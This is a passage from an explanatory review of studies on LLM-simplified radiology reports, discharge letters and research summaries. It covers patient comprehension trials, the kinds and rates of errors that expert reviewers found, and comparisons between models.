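After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio for comprehension was 13.28 (95% confidence interval 9.31 to 18.93). This ratio compares the odds of a high rating, which are the number of patients who give one for each patient who doesn't. It doesn't mean that patients understood thirteen times as much. If 10% of patients with the standard report gave a high rating, an odds ratio of 13.28 would put the share at about 60% with the simplified report. Odds ratios grow very quickly as the gap between two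 groups widens. The 9% and 80% in the table give an odds ratio of about 40, and Yee lists 42.2 for readability and 20.6 for clarity.

The confidence interval around 13.28 is narrower than one score from each of 200 people would normally give. The researchers probably counted several answers from each patient. Doing so without adjusting for it would overstate the precision, but the difference is so large that this hardly matters.

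A more important limitation is that the comprehension score consists entirely of patients' ratings of their own understanding. Nobody tested whether patients could say if their cancer had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, which is the main purpose of a restaging scan. The ratings do at least show that patients knew when they didn't understand, since so few found the standard report easy. By contrast, the Duke patients, who read about other people, were much more confident than their quiz scores justified.

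Alternate assignment is weaker than random assignment. Whoever enrols the next patient knows which report is due and could, even unintentionally, wait until the easier report is due before approaching someone who looks exhausted. The trial also did not hide from patients which kind of report they had, so some may have rated a friendly text generously out of gratitude. These problems could have inflated the difference, but they can hardly explain a jump from 9% to 80%.

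Reading time depends less on opinion, but it is hard to interpret. Patients may have finished five minutes sooner because the text was easier or shorter, or because they felt they had understood enough and stopped. The simplified reports had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8.9, down from 13.7 for the originals but still almost three grades above the American recommendation for education materials.

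### What the radiologists corrected first

Radiologists found errors of all three kinds in Llama's reports:

| Type of error | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Omission | 2% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Inappropriate addition | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Between four and eight of the 100 simplified reports had a severe error, depending on whether any had both a severe factual error and a severe omission. With so few reports, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. Even four in 100 is more than four times the 0.9% rate of clinically significant errors that Alabed and colleagues calculated from two other studies. The definitions of these errors may differ. Cancer staging reports are also hard to simplify, because they compare many lesions with earlier scans and one wrong comparison can make good news look bad.

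Radiologists corrected the reports before patients read them, according to the Technical University of Munich. The trial therefore tested a model and a radiologist working together. Patients who paste a report into a chatbot at home get a version that no radiologist has corrected, and Prucker advises against this.

In a pilot at Emory University in Atlanta, radiologists also edited the AI-written text before patients saw it, and nearly all of their edits were cuts. RT Medical, a radiology trade site, describes the pilot, which Hanzhou Li led and published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology*. In summer 2025, the team enrolled 100 outpatients who were about to have scans. Each later got a login to a web app with a GPT-5 summary of their report, clickable explanations of medical terms, and a software-generated video based on the summary.

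The radiologists removed an average of 24.75 words from each summary and added 0.13, or about 13 words in total if the app had one summary per patient. RT Medical describes the cuts as excess language and potential hallucinations. Perhaps the radiologists added so little because GPT-5 left out almost nothing important, but they may also have noticed sentences that shouldn't be there more easily than missing findings. The Munich radiologists found omissions in seven of 100 reports, although an older model wrote those reports.

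The Emory patients' median rating of their own comprehension rose from 4 to 5 out of 5. This is weak evidence because the pilot had no comparison group. The patients also joined before their scans, so their first rating was probably about earlier reports. When asked which feature helped most, 48% chose the summaries. When asked about summaries that no physician had edited, 26% said they would be "very comfortable" with them and 28% "somewhat comfortable".

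### Patients whose understanding researchers tested

*Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) first tested three LLMs on simplifying a total of 320 radiology reports. Every model made the reports significantly more readable, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model, possibly did best. In a second stage with 800 patients in a clinical setting, simplified reports improved both the patients' own ratings and their objective comprehension, and reduced their medical anxiety.

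This is the best sign so far that the quiz gains among volunteers carry over to patients, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers report the improvements as significant at p < 0.05, but a small difference can pass that threshold when 800 people take part, as one did in the brain MRI trial. They are also cautious, writing of the reports' "potential" to improve comprehension.

Patients with more education understood the reports better, which matches the result for GPT-4's letter in Turin. Among patients with the same level of education, older ones did better than younger ones. Older generations in many countries had less schooling, so a comparison by age alone would mix the two effects. Older patients may do better because they have had more scans and more conversations about them, as cognitive load theory would predict. The older people who join such a study may also be unusually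 healthy and interested.

The researchers conclude that explanations should differ by demographic group. Their results show which patients understood less, but don't establish that tailored explanations would help. A version written for 30-year-olds who left school early might not work any better for them than the general one.

They also found that the models' output was inconsistent and left out anatomical details. GPT-5-mini was also weak on anatomical terms in the test by Paschali and colleagues. Patients may not care which segment of the liver has a cyst, but they need to know which knee or lung a finding is in, especially if they have to describe it to another doctor.

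### Parents and physicians in intensive care

Doctors and families can judge the same simplified text differently. Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, studied notes on 50 children in the cardiac intensive care unit of a Stanford hospital. In July 2025, GPT-4o mini turned two consecutive days of notes on each child into a six- to eight-sentence summary of what had changed. Two parents of heart patients and two paediatric cardiologists rated each summary alongside the original notes. The parents read about other people's children, so the study only approximates patients reading their own records.

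On a scale from 1 to 4, the parents rated the summaries between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The cardiologists' average ratings were 2.97 for how helpful a summary would be to a family, 3.19 for accuracy, 3.04 for completeness, and 2.90 for how well the summaries matched their own clinical view. Parents found the summaries easy to read (3.36), even though the Flesch-Kincaid grade averaged 10.6, above the sixth to eighth grade level the prompt had asked for.

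The difference in helpfulness was statistically significant (p = 0.007), but it is less certain than the p-value suggests. The test treated the 100 ratings from each group as independent, but they came from only ten parents and eight cardiologists, so one generous parent could have raised a good number of the scores. The two groups also answered different questions.

Han and colleagues argue that researchers who ask only clinicians may underestimate how much such summaries help families, since parents rated some summaries very helpful and clinicians considered the same ones unhelpful. Those summaries are also the most worrying, because none of the parents had a medical background. A cardiologist who marked a summary down for leaving out a key change in treatment could see a problem that the parents couldn't, even with the original notes in front of them. To tell whether clinicians undervalued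 a summary or parents missed a flaw in it, researchers would need to check each summary against its notes and ask the parents a few questions about what had happened to the child.

The prompt told GPT-4o mini to describe changes, which could lead a model to invent some for a child whose condition was stable. The researchers didn't see this happen, but the condition of children in intensive care changes a lot from day to day, so their notes were a poor test of this risk.

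### Before the consultation and on the day of discharge

Two randomised trials in Dresden test whether giving patients a simplified letter improves their conversation with a doctor. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes the plans for the trials, each of which was to recruit 300 neurosurgery patients. In AI-INFOCARE, outpatients get a plain version of their referral letter or test findings when they check in, and read it in the waiting room before they discuss treatment. In AI-MEDTALK, patients who have had an operation get a plain version of their discharge letter on the morning they go home, a few hours before the final talk with the surgical team. The comparison groups get usual care and are offered a plain version once the study is over.

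The company Simply Onno built the software on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The software writes one or two pages of German at an intermediate reading level. A member of the study team checks each text against the original using a 12-item checklist, which includes whether the text keeps any language about risk or urgency. One of the investigators has a tie to Simply Onno, and the company contributes resources to the trials.

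The main outcome is a 14-item questionnaire that patients fill in straight after the consultation, covering matters such as whether the doctor explained the options clearly and took their concerns seriously. Patients also rate their own understanding with a single question, doctors rate how difficult they found the encounter, and staff time the conversation. Patients take no quiz, so someone might find out that a patient had misunderstood the summary only through the doctors, who can report any wrong idea the patient picked up from it.

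The outpatient trial, AI-INFOCARE, has almost certainly reported, because two accounts from 2026 fit its design. Cheng (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* that patients who received the summaries beforehand reported better interactions. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026), from the Spanish medical news outlet Redacción Médica, describes a German study in which patients' satisfaction rose modestly and consultations were shorter. No results from AI-MEDTALK have appeared.

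A shorter consultation may mean that the doctor spent less time on basic terms because the patient had already read about them. But patients who think they have understood may also ask fewer questions, which could make them and their doctors less likely to notice something the summary left out. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of getting any plain text in advance, because the comparison group got none. Hasani and colleagues cite an Austrian trial in which patients were more satisfied with discharge letters that people had simplified by hand.

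The New York team that had GPT-4 rewrite 50 discharge summaries in 2023 later tested the idea with patients. NYU Langone Health's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries* (US registry entry NCT06711458) describes a randomised trial with 61 patients on general medical wards. One group got discharge instructions from GPT-4 along with the usual paperwork, and the other got only the paperwork. Everyone knew which group they were in. While the trial was under way, NYU Langone Health said the aim was to see whether patients understood their instructions better and were more satisfied with them. The trial ran from 29 January to 22 May 2025, according to the registry.

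More than eighteen months later, no results have appeared. A trial of this size could reliably detect only a large difference between the groups, around 0.7 standard deviations, so a result showing no clear gain would have been hard to interpret. The missing results still matter, because if small trials reach journals only when they show clear gains, the published record will overstate the benefit.

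Hasani and colleagues list two more trials that were in progress when they wrote. PALLADS, in Germany, tests whether simplified discharge summaries make patients more active in their own care, and NCT06859216 tests plain-language versions of eye clinic notes.

### After the reading

Beyond the reading and the consultation, anxiety is the only effect anyone has measured in patients, and the evidence is mixed. Patients in the *npj Digital Medicine* study were less anxious with simplified reports, but simplification did not change anxiety in the brain MRI trial, where paid readers saw a stranger's report. Patients reading about themselves are the better guide, but the effect may depend on what the report says. A study of mostly normal or reassuring reports would probably find that clear language calms people. Hasani and colleagues recognised that a plain summary could upset patients with a serious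 diagnosis, so they planned to record any distress that needed unplanned clinical support as an adverse event.

Nobody has yet reported whether patients who read an AI-simplified record take their medicines more reliably, keep more follow-up appointments, call or message their clinicians less often, or avoid going back to hospital. The Dresden trials end on the day of the consultation. The Munich team leaves health outcomes to future studies, and Alabed and colleagues say the effect on patient outcomes still needs evaluation.

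One obstacle to detecting an effect on hospital readmissions is sample size. If 15% of patients normally return to hospital within a month, a trial would need about 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 12%. The largest study of patients reading simplified records had 800 people in total.

Phone calls and portal messages are more frequent and much easier to count, but a drop in them would be hard to interpret. Patients might call less because they understood that a cyst is harmless, or because their summary left out a follow-up scan. So far, researchers have studied calls only hypothetically, in the lung screening survey that RSNA describes, where online volunteers were asked whether they would wait or contact a doctor.

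## What simplified versions leave out, change or add

The Munich and Emory patients read reports that a radiologist had corrected. Several teams have had experts compare uncorrected versions with the originals, and the faults they found fall into five groups. The simplified text can leave out something relevant, change the meaning, state something uncertain as fact, add something the original doesn't support, or reassure the reader without grounds.

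### A real example of each fault

Most of the examples come from two studies of scan reports. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 rewrote 60 CT reports on lung and bowel cancer at the Royal Marsden, a cancer hospital in London, once as a summary and once at full length. Three radiologists rated every version and could add comments. In *ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2024), radiologists checked 45 simplified reports that an early ChatGPT had written from three invented originals.

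One of GPT-4's bowel cancer summaries left out lymphangitis. In someone with cancer, this usually means the tumour has spread along the lymph vessels of the lungs, so it was among the most important findings in the report. The summary also left out the radiologist's opinion, the part that pulls the findings together.

In another bowel cancer report, the cancer had spread to the lungs, and GPT-4 described the deposits as "lung cancer spots". A radiologist pointed out that the patient might take this to mean lung cancer, which is a different disease with different treatment. GPT-4 also called a haemangioma, a harmless knot of blood vessels, a "tumour" in the liver. The term is medically correct, but a cancer patient will probably conclude that the cancer has reached the liver.

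In one of the original reports that Jeblick and colleagues used, the phrase "DD distant GBM manifestation" names glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, as a possible explanation for a mass. The only sign of uncertainty is "DD", which stands for differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor is still considering. ChatGPT wrote that the mass "is a type of cancer called a glioblastoma" and presented this as the report's conclusion.

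*FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of an unsupported addition. GPT-4 summarised a trial comparing morphine and steroid injections into arthritic knees, and ended by adding that if "granny or grandpa" had this kind of pain, a morphine injection "could help them better". The medical student who checked the summary said this was technically true but not good advice.

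Jeblick and colleagues also report a case of false reassurance. For a patient with an enlarged thyroid, ChatGPT made up the statement that there were "no signs of cancer in the thyroid gland". Most enlarged thyroids are harmless, so the statement may have been true, but the patient would believe that somebody had looked for cancer and ruled it out.

These groups overlap. The glioblastoma sentence left out a doubt and also changed the diagnosis, so two careful raters could put it in different groups. It's safer to compare the total number of faults between studies than the number in any one group, though even totals need careful comparison.

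The radiologists in the ChatGPT study marked incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 reports (51%), missing information in 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions in 16 (36%). At the Royal Marsden, the most common comments concerned wrong statements (28) and remaining jargon (18). Another 10 concerned missing information and 8 concerned misleading simplifications.

The full-length versions drew about as many comments about wrong statements as the summaries (15 against 13), but fewer from the radiologists about missing information (3 against 6). All nine of those comments about missing information were on bowel cancer reports. The radiologists who read those reports preferred the full-length versions, while the ones who read the lung cancer reports preferred the summaries. The hospital used a different group of three radiologists for each cancer, so the contrast may reflect the radiologists'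 preferences as much as the disease.

### Plainer research summaries were less accurate

Joseph and colleagues studied how research findings change when a model rewrites them for the public. They had GPT-4, Llama-2 and Alpaca (an early open model) each summarise the abstracts of 115 randomised trials in plain language, producing 345 summaries. Two fifth-year medical students scored each summary from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate) on the people studied, the treatment, what it was compared with, the outcome measured and the result. The students also marked everything the model had added and judged whether it was true.

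| Model | Change in reading grade | Average accuracy (1 to 4) | Summaries with at least one false addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.6 grades harder | 3.53 | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 grades easier | 3.33 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2 | 2.9 grades easier | 3.00 | 38.3% |

Alpaca came out as the most accurate mainly because it barely simplified the abstracts. It deleted parts and copied much of the rest, which left little room for false additions. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased and explained the text, which is what lay readers need, but some of their explanations were false. For example, Llama-2 wrote, "Raloxifene is a medicine that can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones." The researchers had only tested whether it had this effect, and they had tested it in rats.

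Joseph and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but they compared only three models, and the result is mostly a contrast between one that copied the text and two that rewrote it. GPT-4 and Llama-2 made the text easier by almost the same amount but differed by a third of a point in accuracy, so the quality of the model mattered as well. According to Young's *Artificial Intelligence Can Help Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*, Jonah Zaretsky, who led the New York study of discharge summaries, has described the same trade-off as a dial between comprehensive and patient-friendly.

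GPT-4 scored higher on the treatment (3.52) and the outcome (3.56) than on the people studied (3.12) and the comparison (3.20). Readers need to know who was studied and what the treatment was compared with to judge whether a finding applies to them. In one trial, some volunteers got general advice on healthy eating and others got personalised advice, which for some included the result of a gene test related to folate, a vitamin. GPT-4 left out the group with general advice. Its summary was easy to follow, but it reported that people with the risk gene ate the same amount of folate as people without it, which is not the comparison the trial was designed to make.

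In *Prevalent knowledge omissions*, Chen and Wang (2026) tried to count the facts lost when language models rewrite medical text. Six models from the ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek families rewrote 100 medical abstracts under eight sets of instructions, which asked for easier or harder text, longer or shorter text, or a combination. GPT-4 then broke each original and each rewrite into small facts that link a disease to something else, such as a cause, a symptom or a drug, and the researchers counted how many of the original facts remained.

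On average, the models left out about half of the original facts and added about 10% that the originals didn't contain. Omissions were 6% to 13% higher in versions for middle-school readers than in versions for postgraduates. Even when told to make the text longer, the models left out about a third of the facts or more. Follow-up prompts that targeted the most common omissions made no significant difference.

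Losing "half the knowledge" is less serious than it sounds, because a good version of a pharmacology abstract for a twelve-year-old should leave a lot out, and this method gives a laboratory detail the same weight as a warning. The count also depends on how well GPT-4 recognises a fact in different words. On a second check, between 65% and 86% of the facts that first looked new were restatements of the original. Chen and Wang corrected for this, but some of the facts counted as omitted may also have been restated. The comparison between reading levels is more reliable than the headline figure, since the same method measured both.

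### Small models that hospitals can run themselves

Privacy rules stop many hospitals from sending patient records to an outside company, and few hospitals can afford the hardware to run the largest models. Researchers therefore test smaller models. Two studies from 2026 suggest that small models have more trouble with patients' documents.

Researchers at the Carlos III University of Madrid published their study in *Scientific Reports*, and the university describes it in Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026). The team started with 50 medical reports based on clinical cases from the Andalusian Society of Family and Community Medicine. Specialists in cognitive accessibility, who make text usable for people with intellectual or reading difficulties, adapted each report three times under an international plain-language standard. The team used the resulting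 150 texts to train the models further and to evaluate them.

The models were two sizes of Llama 3.2, two versions of Salamandra, RigoChat-v2 and Medical-mT5. They had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion had the best overall balance, and RigoChat-v2 with 7 billion was better on quality and readability. All four model families oversimplified by removing details that patients need, hallucinated by inventing or altering clinical information, and produced incoherent text with fragments or abrupt jumps.

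The university's account gives no rates for these errors, so it shows only that extra training on expert examples didn't eliminate them. Patients can easily spot incoherence, but not a detail missing from a fluent paragraph.

In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) had six open models write patient-friendly versions of 14 real French-language discharge letters from the internal medicine department at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. The models had 8 to 24 billion parameters and included Mistral-Small, Phi4 and Llama 3.1. Two clinicians scored each version on 11 criteria, including accuracy, completeness and safety. Their ratings generally fell between "dissatisfied" and "neutral", and no model was consistently satisfactory.

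The other tasks in the study help explain why. The researchers hid two sentences about a purple dinosaur in long discharge letters, and Llama 3.1 found them almost every time. Three models also translated letters into English to the clinicians' satisfaction. But when the models had to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in real letters, the best scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So small models can find a stated fact and translate text, but they often fail to recognise what is clinically important, which they need to do to decide what to keep in a patient's version.

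In this study, clinicians found invented content in 55% of one model's outputs, but those were translations, and the model had a fault that cut its output short. They found none in 20 translations by Mistral-Small.

Hospitals that can use larger models through a secure contract have better options. The Royal Marsden, for example, ran GPT-4 in its own protected cloud. Others can run a larger model themselves, as the Munich hospital did with Llama.

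### Where the damage concentrates

The rates in this table come from different definitions and different judges, so only large differences mean much.

| Kind of text | Source | Model | What the judges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | Naidu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Invented content in 2–5% |
| Hand and wrist scans | Naidu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Invented content in 3–6% |
| Foot and ankle scans | Naidu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Invented content in 4–7% |
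| Cancer CT scans | Munich trial | Llama 3.3 70B | Omissions in 7%, factual errors in 6%, additions in 3% |
| Hospital discharge summaries | Zaretsky and colleagues | GPT-4 | Some inaccuracy in 46% of reviews, a safety concern in 18% |
| Trial abstracts | Joseph and colleagues | GPT-4 | False additions in 31% of summaries |

The first three rows come from *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026), a review of 49 studies. Each row covers 300 reports, and the differences between the joints are too small to mean anything. Discharge summaries stand out, but they cover a whole hospital stay, often with several illnesses, and GPT-4 had cut them to about a quarter of their length. Either the breadth of the summaries or the amount of shortening could explain the difference, and the study can't separate the two.

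Newer models have done well on some specialist scan reports. According to Mass General Brigham's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, two neuroradiologists found low rates of clinically relevant errors when GPT-4o simplified 500 brain and spine reports. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, radiologists judged that summaries of 30 neuroradiology reports represented the findings "extremely" or "very" well in 100 of 120 ratings. Ribeiro and colleagues cite that study as evidence of omissions and wrong emphasis. Emphasis doesn't fit neatly into any of the five groups, because a version can include every finding and still put a trivial one first.

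**Uncertain findings** are the most consistent weak point. ChatGPT mishandled the abbreviation "DD", and GPT-5-mini missed about half of the changes involving "suspicious" in the test by Paschali and colleagues. Evidence from cancer staging, which describes how far a tumour has spread, is consistent with this. *LLM-powered prostate cancer staging from PSMA-PET/CT reports using PROMISE v2* tested a small model on reports of a scan that highlights prostate cancer cells. The model did well on spread to lymph nodes and distant organs, which radiologists tend to state outright. It struggled with how far the tumour had grown locally, where radiologists write phrases like "focal suspicion of minimal extracapsular extension", meaning that the cancer may have just broken through the edge of the prostate.

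Better models make fewer staging errors, but they still make some. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of those tested in *Automated PROMISE V2 Scoring from PSMA PET/CT Reports Using Large Language Models*, was wrong in 13.5% of cases. Both studies asked for a formal category, which a letter to a patient doesn't have to include. But a model that misreads the stage can't reliably explain to the patient how far the cancer has spread.

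The evidence here on **pathology** reports consists mostly of ratings, and none of it measures how often the rewritten versions were wrong. In *Evaluation of prostate cancer pathology reports generated by ChatGPT*, surgeons rated 95% of the rewritten reports on removed prostates as patient-friendly, but only 77% of those on biopsies, which they also found less well structured (69% against 96%). A biopsy report typically lists many small tissue samples, some with cancer and some without, whereas a report on the whole prostate can give one overall result. Pathology also showed the smallest gain of the documents in the Mainz experiment.

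Uncertainty can be the entire message of a **genetic result**. A "variant of uncertain significance" is a change in a gene that nobody can yet classify as harmful or harmless. In *Written communication of whole genome sequencing results*, an evaluation of letters that NHS clinicians wrote to patients, all 10 letters about such variants discussed the uncertainty, as did 11 of 14 letters about tests that had found nothing. A model that removed this uncertainty would misstate the patient's result.

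Tests of simplification in genetics have used general leaflets, which are easier to simplify because they contain no individual results. Naghdi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-simplified information to advance reproductive genetic literacy and health equity*, had four models rewrite 30 leaflets on reproductive testing for people with low literacy. Gemini and Copilot produced the simplest versions, at reading grades 6.4 and 6.8. Experts who didn't know which model had written each text rated GPT-4's versions, which averaged grade 7.9, highest for accuracy and completeness. GPT-3.5's versions were harder to read than GPT-4's but scored lower, so a higher reading grade didn't guarantee accuracy.

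**Patients with many medicines** often start with a poor understanding of them. *The quality and safety of using generative AI*, on discharge instructions, cites evidence that more than half of patients misunderstand what a medicine is for, how much to take or how often after they leave hospital. Clearer instructions could therefore prevent many errors, and the Tübingen actors gained most on medication. But medication mistakes can also do harm quickly. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, raters scored how strongly they agreed that a set of instructions was harmful or incorrect, so lower scores were better. ChatGPT-4.0 averaged 1.64 and the small Llama 3.1 averaged 2.41, which fell to 1.98 when Llama could look up reference material. A hospital can't tell from these average ratings how many instructions were dangerous. Interactions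 between medicines are harder still, because each instruction can be correct while the combination is wrong.

**Incidental findings**, the ones nobody was looking for, appeared in 8 of 20 spine reports in *Enhancing Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI) Report Comprehension in Spinal Trauma*. The researchers judged that GPT-4o explained all of them appropriately, as probably benign and needing follow-up. That is sensible for most of them, which were things like kidney cysts. But "probably benign" is much less safe for a thickened oesophagus, which was also among the findings and can be a sign of cancer as well as of simple inflammation, and the surgeons who reviewed the reports were spine specialists.

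Numbers have had the least attention. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting errors in AI-written clinical text, has a category for altered vital signs, such as a blood pressure of 120/80 that becomes 180/120. That example is invented, and a patient who knew their usual reading would probably notice the change. The real case from Jeblick and colleagues is more typical of simplification. ChatGPT described a growing mass that had reached 22 mm as a "small, abnormal growth that has gotten bigger". This replaced the measurement with an opinion that the patient couldn't compare with the next scan. A model could do the same by rewriting a 3% risk as "low".

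### How to read an error rate

Published error rates for simplified medical texts run from below 1% to above 50%. Much of that range comes from how researchers counted.

An error rate can vary greatly depending on whether it counts instructions or patients. If a model gets 1% of medicine instructions wrong and the errors are independent, a patient with ten medicines has a nearly 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of receiving at least one wrong instruction. A researcher could truthfully report either figure. The Royal Marsden's 28 comments about wrong statements may not match the number of errors, because several radiologists may have commented on the same sentence, and a radiologist who noticed an error may not have commented on it.

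In the meta-analysis by Alabed and colleagues, 353 of 7,774 simplified reports (4.5%) had some kind of error. Their pooled estimate for the same reports is 7.2%, because the statistical model gives small studies more weight than their share of the reports.

Judges also disagree about what counts as an error. For *CARE* (2026), a project on the safety of medical summaries, two clinicians labelled the same 228 sentences. One marked 12 as unsupported by the source and the other marked 6, and they agreed on only 4. They agreed more closely on a set of 465 sentences, where they marked 32 and 28 and had 24 in common. For important omissions, their agreement was 0.85 on one set of documents and 0.72 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. If a study used only one judge, a different judge could easily have found half or double the rate.

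*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* presents individual cases of errors without estimating how common they are, because its researchers didn't think people could label the errors reliably. The paper defines an omission as missing information that was "necessary for safe and effective patient care", which requires someone to decide what was necessary.

Severity matters at least as much as frequency. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists judged simplified findings accurate 85% of the time. The other 15% could include anything from a clumsy phrase to a missed tumour. Naidu and colleagues report that 80% of the AI summaries in the randomised trial by Berigan and colleagues needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements, but they put the need for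 professional review below 10% in observational studies. The difference may be partly because the trial used Bard, an early model. It may also be because an editor about to send a text to a real patient has more reason to change it than a rater filling in a form.

Finally, many error rates don't count omissions. CuraView's seven types of error, ranked by clinical risk, all concern sentences in the AI's text that conflict with the record or have no support in it. Checking the new version sentence by sentence can't reveal a missing sentence, so a checker has to start from the original. The 2–7% rates for knees, hands and feet also count only invented content. In the New York reviews of discharge summaries, omissions were six times as common as inventions, so many texts can be incomplete even when the hallucination rate is low.

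### What a 1% rate means for a hospital

If a hospital sent patients 100,000 simplified reports a year and 1% had a clinically significant error, roughly the pooled rate for radiology, that would be 1,000 reports a year, or about 19 a week. The 95% confidence interval around the pooled rate, 0.6% to 1.5%, gives a range of 600 to 1,500 reports a year. It covers only chance variation, so the rate at a hospital with sicker patients or a weaker model could be well outside it. At Munich's rate of at least four severe errors per 100 reports, there would be at least 4,000 severe errors a year before anyone corrected them.

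The risk also accumulates for patients who have many scans. Someone with cancer who is scanned every three months for five years receives 20 reports. If each report has a 1% chance of a significant error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A hospital would struggle to detect such errors with a small pilot. If it checked 300 randomly chosen reports and found no significant error, it could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below 1%, which allows nearly 1,000 affected reports a year. To show a rate below one in a thousand, it would have to check about 3,000 reports without finding any errors. Most of the audits here covered fewer than 100 originals.

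Fewer than 1,000 patients would be harmed, because many will talk to a doctor who has read the original, and some errors will concern things the patient already knows. Nobody has measured how many fewer. People also misunderstand the original reports. Readers in Mainz got 38% of questions wrong with the originals and 18% with simplified versions, so simplifying reports on a large scale would prevent many misunderstandings. A hospital can't simply subtract the errors that simplification introduces from the misunderstandings it prevents, since nobody graded the quiz mistakes for severity, and patients who know they don't understand a report can still ask someone what it means.

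## Whether newer models do better

GPT-4 or an older model wrote most of the texts that readers and clinicians have judged so far, but people who use a chatbot today get a newer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a new default model replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for ChatGPT's free users on 6 August 2026. None of the quiz experiments described so far compared an older and a newer model's versions of the same text, so they can't confirm the reasonable expectation that patients understand more with each new generation of models.

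### One model, very different gains

This table lists the main comprehension tests, roughly from the oldest model to the newest.

| Model | Study and time of test | Compared with | Readers' scores with the LLM's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Bert and colleagues, 2023 version | A hospital letter | 30 points higher (public), 15 higher (students) |
| GPT-4 | Kumar and colleagues, 2023–24 | Discharge summaries | 30 points higher |
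| GPT-4 | Holderried and colleagues, 2024 | Hospital letters | 7 points higher |
| GPT-4 | Guo and colleagues, published 2025 | Journals' lay summaries | Lower |
| ChatGPT 4.0 | Stephan and colleagues, 2025 | Five hospital documents | 20 points higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Guidroz and colleagues, published 2025 | Texts on six subjects | 4 points higher |
| ChatGPT-4o | Split trial, 2025–26 | Cochrane's lay summaries | No significant difference |
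| ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking | Alarifi and colleagues, published 2026 | A brain MRI report | 2 points higher |
| GPT-5.2, after a chat | Chan and colleagues, published 2026 | Cochrane's lay summaries | Higher |

Results with GPT-4 alone ranged from a 30-point gain to a loss. OpenAI updated the model over time and the prompts differed, but most of that spread must come from differences in the documents, readers and questions. Plotting gain against model release date would show simplification getting less useful every year, a trend no more believable than the opposite.

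### Models that rewrote the same texts

Direct comparisons avoid this problem, but nearly all of them use only readability formulas or ratings. In one, between May and July 2024, researchers asked four chatbots to simplify 60 texts from German-language health websites for someone with no medical knowledge "without reducing the content". They scored the results with the Wiener Sachtextformel, a German readability formula whose scores roughly correspond to years of schooling.

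| Version | Average grade | Texts at grade 8.0 or below | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.2 | 0 | 1,409 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 11 | 278 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 10.6 | 5 | About 420 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 9.0 | 11 | 1,040 |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 11.7 | 0 | 570 |

The third column applies one cut-off to the published scores for each text. The researchers report that 20 of ChatGPT-3.5's texts and half of Copilot's reached eighth grade, but those counts seem to include scores of up to 8.9, while the count for ChatGPT-4o doesn't.

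ChatGPT-4o, the newer OpenAI model, scored worse on the readability formula than ChatGPT-3.5. This doesn't show that it was worse for readers, because ChatGPT-3.5 had kept only a fifth of the words, despite the instruction. Copilot kept far more and still got the easiest reading grade. It accepted only 4,000 characters at a time, so the researchers entered the texts in pieces, which probably limited how much it could summarise.

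This study doesn't show which chatbot was most accurate, because the three reviewers who checked the rewritten texts, all trained in medical informatics, agreed only 55% of the time. They did find clear errors. Copilot wrote that "endometrial cancer is the most common cancer among women in Germany", when breast cancer is. Another original text described inflammation of the heart muscle as an important cause of sudden cardiac death in athletes, but the rewritten version said it is often the reason when athletes suddenly die.

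*An Architectural Advantage of the Instruction-Tuned LLM in Containing the Readability-Accuracy Tension* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared two open models on biomedical abstracts that people had also simplified. Mistral-Small 3 represented models trained to follow instructions directly, and Qwen2.5 32B represented those trained to reason first.

| Measure | Human experts | Mistral | Qwen |
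|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch Reading Ease (higher is easier) | 39.8 | 42.1 | 43.6 |
| Dale-Chall grade (lower is easier) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| BERTScore, similarity of meaning to the original (maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Vocabulary kept from the original | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

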